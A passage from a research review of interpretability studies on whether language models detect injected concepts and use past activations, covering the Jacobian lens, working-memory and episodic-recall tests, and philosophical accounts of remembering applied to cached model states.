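Here *i* is the injected concept and *j* is the one selected. The result is 0 bits if the selection is unrelated to the injection and log<sub>2</sub> 9 ≈ 3.17 bits if the selection is always right. The explanatory document raised the result from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and 1.05 bits is equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely concepts to about four. The highest value across 24 combinations of question and document was 1.66 bits.

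These figures come from the logit lens at layer 62; the signal was weaker in the model's final output. Success varied greatly between concepts. With the explanatory document, the readout identified "programming" 99.7% and "truth" 95.6% of the time, but these two concepts made up 75% of all selections. It identified "bread" only 0.2% of the time.

In the main model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68), but this relationship was weak and not statistically significant in the two larger models. The prompt that produced the best identification in the main model left detection no better than chance. The cached states can thus help select the right concept even when the model does not report an injection.

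### A general shift towards "yes"

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that an injection made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say "yes" whether or not the question was about the injection. They injected a concept into one sentence and asked whether the model had detected it. At the first layer and the highest strength, the score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19, compared with 3.22 for factual questions whose answer was obviously "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

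Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran a similar check on their 32-billion-parameter model. Questions with obvious answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a large change in the scores can barely move a probability that is near zero. For example, a shift that raises 0.8% to 39.9% would raise 0.001% to only about 0.08%. Questions on which the model was less certain, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. A general shift may therefore explain part of the effect.

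A general bias towards answering "yes" is unlikely to explain all reports of injected concepts. Random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) also took pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B detected well and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. The model reported an injection both times for 23.3% of pairs, whereas a vector that only pushed it towards "yes" should push it towards "no" when reversed.

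Even the small Llama model did well when asked to locate an injected concept or compare injection strengths, rather than answer "yes" or "no". Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

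The model showed both abilities only when the injection was in the first few layers. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, the attention of all 32 heads in layer 3 increased most towards the injected sentence. This could be enough to answer the question if the heads attend to the unusual activations and the model then reports that sentence's number. The test shows that a model can use a disturbance in its earlier activations to answer a question, but not that it represents the disturbance as a thought.

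### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injected-thought test on two much larger open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of usable answers but named the right concept in at most 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the maximums were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

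The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". The wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into the answer, while correct guesses took up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is.

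When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but named the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the middle or later layers. So in the original test, Qwen named the concept correctly partly because the vector was acting while it wrote. A model can also name a concept without first detecting the injection. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), two models with recurrent states ranked the injected word first in 49 of 101 and 93 of 99 cases, after the researchers supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought".

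The detection was not very specific. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a setting where its answers about itself clearly differed from those about another model, it said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands. Its detection rate at that setting was higher than 29%, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some real detection remains.

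The list test in *Latent Introspection* seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion, since the model could often select the right concept after the injection had stopped. They reply that an injected vector can persist in the cache and affect the selection without the model recognising it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and claim only that the model's responses carry information about whether a concept was injected, and which one.

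### What would count as introspection

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A report must depend on internal states beyond what the input reveals, which concept injection ensures by design, and it must come from a representation of those states as such. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. The rule could be highly accurate, but it only measures a quantity and does not represent the system's own states.

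They also tested whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. Besides normal and injection trials, they ran trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected injections with few false alarms on normal trials, but they often reported an injection on the "obsession" trials too. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that there was an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that there was no intervention.

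This is good evidence that the models cannot tell where a disturbance came from, but weaker evidence that they lack access to their internal states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that an instruction to be obsessed with a concept also changes the activations, so a model might have access to the change and still be wrong about its source. Singh and colleagues themselves do not treat identifying the source as a test of their second condition. They think showing that a model meets it will require evidence about the model's mechanisms as well as its answers.

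### A circuit for detecting injections

Macar and colleagues traced such a mechanism in Gemma3-27B. Features in later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates and let the model answer "yes". Restoring the top gates to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their suppressed values without an injection made the model report one up to 25.1% of the time.

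When the model was given an affirmative opening, the same restoration reduced its ability to name the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and identification therefore seem to rely on largely separate mechanisms, which fits the behaviour of the larger models.

The ability to tell injections from normal trials came from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared only after the stage that trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Removing a direction associated with refusal raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. This supports the idea that training makes models deny injections they could otherwise report, though nobody has shown that the same features cause the late drop in *Latent Introspection*.

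The circuit seems to respond to a disturbance at the current position and may have little to do with earlier activations. Macar and colleagues recorded these features at the last token of the prompt, and removing any one attention layer hardly affected detection. To detect an injection from its cache, a model would also need attention to bring some trace of the injection forward, as the heads in the small Llama model appear to do.

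### Influence, content and recognition of the past

There is good evidence that a model's past activations causally affect its later answers. In both the prior-intention experiment and *Latent Introspection*, changing these activations altered later answers even though the text was identical. Changing cached states similarly altered decisions in the cache-editing experiments. It is harder to tell how much models rely on past activations in ordinary use. Without an injection, the activations always match the text, so an answer based on them may be the same as one worked out again from the text.

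Models can use some of the content of their earlier activations, but unreliably. The evidence is strongest when the model only has to select an injected concept from a list, and even then the result depends on the concept and on reading an intermediate layer. Asking the model to name the concept without a list is a poor measure if the injection continues while the model writes.

None of these experiments shows that a model recognises an earlier state as past. The closest evidence is that injecting "bread" before the answer made Opus 4.1 accept the word, while injecting it afterwards did not. An attention head that compares the answer with the tokens before it could produce this difference without representing when anything happened. A more direct test would inject the same concept during either an earlier turn or the current question, and ask the model which. It would need several earlier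 turns, and trials in which the concept appeared in the text, to show that the model was not just following the most unusual activations.

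## Working memory, episodic memory and remembering in transformers

The working definition of memory requires only a stored state that later computation can address and that affects the output. Psychology and philosophy use narrower terms. Working memory keeps a small amount of information ready for use, such as a phone number someone is about to dial. Episodic memory is memory of particular events. Philosophers who write about remembering also ask what must connect a past event to the present thought of it.

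Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, put the capacity of human working memory at about three or four items. People can hold these items while doing something else and use them in many ways, such as repeating a number, adding to it or comparing it with another. A transformer's context can hold many thousands of tokens, so it is a poor match for working memory. A better candidate is whatever small part of each activation the model is using at the moment.

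### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a method for finding such a part. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the logit lens, which assumes that intermediate layers encode information in the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens instead measures how a small change at layer *l* affects the final layer:

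$$J_l=\mathbb E_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Here *h<sub>l,t</sub>* is the residual stream at position *t* after layer *l*, and *h*<sub>final,*t'*</sub> is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix of how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in the earlier one changes slightly. The average covers 1,000 texts. The lens then reads an activation as follows:

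$$\text{lens}(h_l)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The result ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the activation pushes the model to produce each token, now or later. If *J<sub>l</sub>* left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The averaging filters out effects specific to a single text, so a direction keeps a high average for "key" if it raises that token's score in most texts, but not if it does so in only one.

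Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called a lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations that a few of these vectors, usually up to 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. To exchange one concept for another, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each lens vector an activation contains and swap the two amounts:

$$h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),\qquad c=V^{+}h$$

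The matrix *V* contains the two lens vectors, *V*<sup>+</sup> is its pseudoinverse, *c* holds the two amounts, and σ swaps them. The rest of the activation stays the same.

### Holding a concept during other work

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" across a range of layers, then the rest of "crookedly" in the last few. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers. Neither number was in the prompt, so the model evidently did the calculation while it copied.

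Without an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear more often, much as people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one. Telling the model to think about the concept made it appear more often still. But merely mentioning a concept could evoke it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, so some of the effect of the instructions may be priming rather than deliberate control.

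The copying test also does not show whether the model holds the concept the way a person does. The spoken phone number is gone once the speaker stops, but the instruction about citrus fruits stays in the key-value cache, so the model could fetch "orange" again at every position instead of holding it. To test this, a researcher could let the model copy a few words, block all further attention to the instruction, and check whether "orange" remains.

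Attention seems to carry such concepts between positions. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that copied lens vectors most strongly and accurately. Ablating these heads cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while ablating random heads did not reduce it.

Anthropic invited experts to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache proposed a further test based on delays. The first word of each sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", and the number of words in between varies. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired completion over longer gaps but not when the two words were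 adjacent. This is closer to a test of working memory, although "violin" also stays in the cache.

### One concept, many uses

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

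Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the answer. If the vector for "ant" already contained some of the answer "6", both swaps should take effect in the same layers.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They represented each intermediate concept by an average of activations, without using the lens, and split this vector into parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside accounted for only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance.

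| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space activity held at its normal values | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the part outside the J-space works mostly by changing what later layers write into it.

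Working memory should also make one item available for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Over 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The evidence that an item is available for different purposes is therefore good for some concepts and weak for others.

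Some uses of the same information bypass the J-space. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active lens vectors at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgments. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

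### How much the J-space can hold

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors were active beyond what random directions would give, and they accounted for less than 10% of the activation's variance. Twenty-five is more than three or four, but several vectors can belong to one idea. For example, after the model read "shark", the vectors for "whale", "fish" and "ocean" were also active.

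To count separate items, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the words ranked in the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared in the top 25 of at least one middle layer, though a single layer had only one or two. The number did not grow as the list got longer. When the words were related, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category instead of recalling the items. When the list moved on to a new category, the old words dropped out of the top 25 within a few words.

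The limit applies only to what is active at one position, because the model can still retrieve any word in the list through attention. Human working memory can also draw on a much larger long-term store, so this difference is smaller than it first appears. The exact number depends on the cut-off of 25, but the contrast between related and unrelated lists held with other cut-offs.

### Commentaries and a partial replication

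Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the shared workspace in global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when the workspace makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues note that the theory concerns access to information, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark but see important differences from the human workspace, where loops between brain regions sustain activity. A transformer passes information through its layers once per token and has no activity between tokens. They suggest that processing information through successive layers and feeding each generated token back into the model may partly substitute for these loops. They also say that Claude lacks an episodic memory because a conversation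 does not change its long-term connections.

The philosophers and consciousness researchers Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream, whose contents compete for entry and influence one another. They find strong evidence that language models have such a set but are not fully convinced that the models have such a stream. They also doubt the capacity estimates, because tokens don't match concepts well. "Sheepdog" may have no token of its own, while "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have one.

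Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, finds the evidence for a kind of working memory convincing, meaning a space for intermediate results during a single pass through the layers. This is a narrower claim than holding information over time. Nanda's team repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to think of a concept worked moderately well. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words succeeded, but tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or the model's weaker abilities.

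On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, the reverse of what Gurnee and colleagues found in the relevant layers. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" differ by a simple direction meaning "capital of", the model can reach "Paris" without a separate step through "France". Nanda still considers the core claims replicated, but the control that made the reasoning result persuasive in Claude did not replicate in Qwen.

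The Jacobian lens also performs poorly on GPT-2 small and medium, which have 124 and 355 million parameters. The logit lens ranks the model's next token higher at 33 of the 34 layers tested. This is weak evidence about a workspace, because an intermediate concept such as "spider" should differ from the next token. Even in Claude, the Jacobian lens rarely predicts the next token before the last few layers. It also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the next five tokens, which is more troubling because its average includes effects on later positions. The GPT-2 tests did not include searches for intermediate steps or concept swaps. They are therefore evidence against the lens as a general tool for small models, but they don't settle whether those models have anything like working memory.

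### Choosing what to store

People also have to control what enters their working memory and what they retrieve from it. Soni and colleagues tested whether transformers learn this control, known as gating. They trained small attention-only models, with two layers of two heads, on a task from human research. Each item in a sequence specifies one of two registers, a symbol, and whether to store or ignore the symbol. The model first has to output whether the symbol matches the one last stored in that register.

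The models learned to use keys to control storage and queries to control retrieval. Symbols with a "store" instruction received 86.8% of the attention in the second layer, and those with an "ignore" instruction received 0.4%. Changing "store" to "ignore" only in a symbol's key moved attention away from that symbol in every test. Changing the register only in the query moved attention to the symbol stored in the other register.

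The models learned this control only when the task required it. When each register had its own set of symbols and ignored symbols came from a third set, the models could do well without gating and did not learn it. Adding a third register to the original task lowered final accuracy to 95.4%, although the whole sequence was still in the context. Soni and colleagues compare this to a limit on human capacity that comes from managing items rather than storing them. The result from one extra register is weak evidence for such a limit, since a harder task could lower a small model's accuracy for other reasons. The interventions on keys and queries are better evidence that attention can learn selective storage and retrieval.

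### Recalling what came next

Episodic memory has a different behavioural signature. Suppose someone studies the list "cup, tree, lamp, coin, shoe" and then recalls the words in any order. After "lamp", the person is more likely to recall "coin" or "tree" than words from further away. Psychologists call this contiguity and measure it by lag, the distance between two successive recalls in the original list:

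$$\text{CRP}(\text{lag})=\frac{\text{number of recalls that moved by this lag}}{\text{number of times such a move was possible}}$$

CRP stands for conditional response probability. In people, it is high for items studied just before or after the one just recalled, and higher for the next item than for the previous one. A common explanation is context reinstatement: recalling "lamp" brings back part of the mental context in which the person studied it, and that context cues nearby items.

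In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested for such effects while controlling for word meaning. They repeated one token, the anchor, throughout a sequence of random tokens and again at the end of the prompt. Averaging over about 5,000 random sequences ensured that no position had likelier tokens than another. They tested four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size state.

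All seven models favoured tokens that had come directly after an earlier anchor, but the anchor that mattered most varied by model. Mistral favoured tokens that followed anchors near the end, while Falcon-Mamba favoured those that followed anchors near the beginning. Gemma's preference moved from the middle to the end as the number of anchors grew.

In another test, each "episode" consisted of a unique context token, an anchor token shared by all episodes, and a unique target token, with 200 random tokens between episodes. The prompt ended with one episode's context token and the anchor. Most models gave the highest probability to that episode's target and some probability to the targets of other episodes. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, especially for episodes near the end. According to the paper's abstract, retrieval was weakest for episodes in the middle, but the detailed results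 mostly show that the other models retrieved later episodes better.

Induction heads account for much of this behaviour in transformers. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores reduced the preference for the next token more than ablating random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons, and often made the models worse at separating episodes. Induction-style copying evidently doesn't require attention heads, since state-space and recurrent models do it too. In those models, removing the 5% of channels that contributed most to the preference for the next token reduced it by 68% to 98%, compared with 6% to 43% for random channels.

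Researchers at Indiana University compared these patterns with human recall. Their transformer had a sharp peak at a lag of +1, and ablating its induction heads nearly removed the peak. They conclude that current models often continue a sequence from the cue instead of restoring the context around it. On this evidence, the models show the forward part of contiguity but not the broader recall of nearby items that restoring the context would produce.

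The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models. A person in a recall experiment can name the words in any order, whereas a language model's usual task is to continue the text. A model's preference for what came next may therefore reflect the task as much as its memory. Asking a model to name other items from the same part of a list would be closer to the human experiment.

### Keys as cues

The encoding specificity principle, which Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson set out in 1973, holds that a cue works to the extent that it matches what a person stored when the memory formed. For example, someone who studied "black" together with "train" may later recall "black" better when given "train" than when given "white". In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) suggest that attention works similarly: queries and keys match cues, and values hold the content.

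Dinh and colleagues exchanged keys, values or both between prompts about different facts. Exchanging only the values made models of 7 to 20 billion parameters give the other prompt's answer in about 50% to 90% of cases. Exchanging only the keys lowered accuracy on the original fact to about 30% to 40%, which they compare to having a word on the tip of the tongue. This drop is hard to interpret, because combining one prompt's keys with another's values could disrupt the model in general. Exchanging both always gave the other prompt's answer, which is unsurprising because nearly everything the final token could attend to then came from that prompt.

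In a second experiment, Dinh and colleagues set the keys of important words to zero while models recited passages from books learned in training. In most models, this harmed recitation more than zeroing the keys of random words, but there was almost no difference in the two Llama 2 models. A zero key gives a word an attention score of 0, which still leaves a positive weight after the softmax. It therefore doesn't prevent attention to the word, although Dinh and colleagues treat it as doing so.

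Both experiments concern knowledge from training, not events in the context, and neither varies the conditions in which the model stored the information. They are stronger evidence that keys and values have different roles than they are for encoding specificity. The lookback mechanism is a closer parallel to encoding specificity, because a question about Carla's cup supplies the same labels that the model stored alongside "coffee".

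### The causal theory of remembering

A person can describe a past event correctly without remembering it, for example after seeing a photograph. In *Remembering* (1966), the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed that someone remembers an event only if three conditions hold:

1. They now represent the event with reasonable accuracy.
2. They experienced the event.
3. The experience produced a state in them, or a series of states, that helps to produce the present representation.

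The state in the third condition is the memory trace. It has to preserve the structure of the experience, somewhat as the groove of a record preserves the structure of the music.

One of their examples shows why an ordinary causal link to a past experience is not enough for remembering. Kent sees the details of a car accident and describes them to a friend, Gray. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of that period, and Gray tells Kent what happened. Kent later forgets that Gray told him but can still describe the first accident. Kent's experience helped cause this description, but Kent does not remember the accident, because the causal link ran through Gray and not through a trace in Kent.

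On Martin and Deutscher's account, people can remember something without knowing that they are remembering it. For example, a painter may paint a farmyard that they believe is imaginary but that reproduces one they saw in childhood. If the painting depends on a trace of that experience, the painter is remembering the farmyard.

Simulationists reject the third condition. In *Mental Time Travel* (2016), Kourken Michaelian argues that remembering is a form of imagining the past. Psychological research shows that people construct memories from many sources, and he takes this to mean that a memory need not contain information from a trace of the original event. It must instead come from a properly functioning, reliable system whose purpose is to represent episodes from the person's own past. Critics object that this account makes it hard to exclude cases like Kent's, in which someone relearns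 an event instead of remembering it.

### A kept cache and a rebuilt one

The following analysis applies these theories to transformers and is original to this report, not a view that Martin and Deutscher or Michaelian put forward. Suppose a user writes "The red box holds a key" and returns an hour later to ask what the box holds. The company may have kept the cache from the first turn, or it may have discarded the cache, in which case the application sends the whole conversation for a new prefill. The states and the answer are the same either way, apart from small rounding differences.

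Both answers meet the first condition of the causal theory. Whether they meet the second is doubtful, because nobody knows whether a model experiences anything. If processing the sentence can stand in for experience, only the answer from the kept cache meets the third condition. The kept cache contains states that the first prefill produced, and these states help to produce the answer. Moving the states to another chip or a disk doesn't matter, since Martin and Deutscher allow a series of states to link the experience to the remembering. The rebuilt cache depends only on the text, which the user wrote before the first prefill, so the first prefill is not one of its causes.

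A researcher could tell the cases apart by intervening between the turns, provided the software reuses a kept cache without checking it against the text:

| Change made between the turns | Kept cache | Rebuilt cache |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "key" with "ring" in the cached states | answer can change to "ring" | answer stays "key" |
| Replace "key" with "ring" in the saved text | answer stays "key" | answer changes to "ring" |

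In the first row, the researcher must also change any later states that contain "key". For the rebuilt cache, the first change comes just before the software discards the old states.

The model's own replies match Kent's case more closely. Suppose the model chose the word "bread" in the first turn. Its earlier activations caused the word, the application saved it, and a new prefill processed it. The earlier computation then helped cause the later answer, but only through a record outside the network, much as Kent's experience reached Kent again through Gray. Notes that an agent saves to a file and reads in a later session work the same way.

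This verdict depends on whether the application counts as part of the system. If it does, the saved text is inside the system and could serve as a trace of the model's earlier choice. It would still not be a trace of how the model processed the user's sentence, because the file would contain that sentence even if the first prefill had never happened.

A simulationist has no reason to treat the kept and rebuilt caches differently, because the same process produces both answers equally reliably and the theory doesn't require a surviving trace. Whether either answer counts as remembering depends on whether the model has a system whose purpose is to represent its own past. Answering a question about a red box doesn't require such a system, because the model can answer correctly without representing the earlier turn as something that happened to it.
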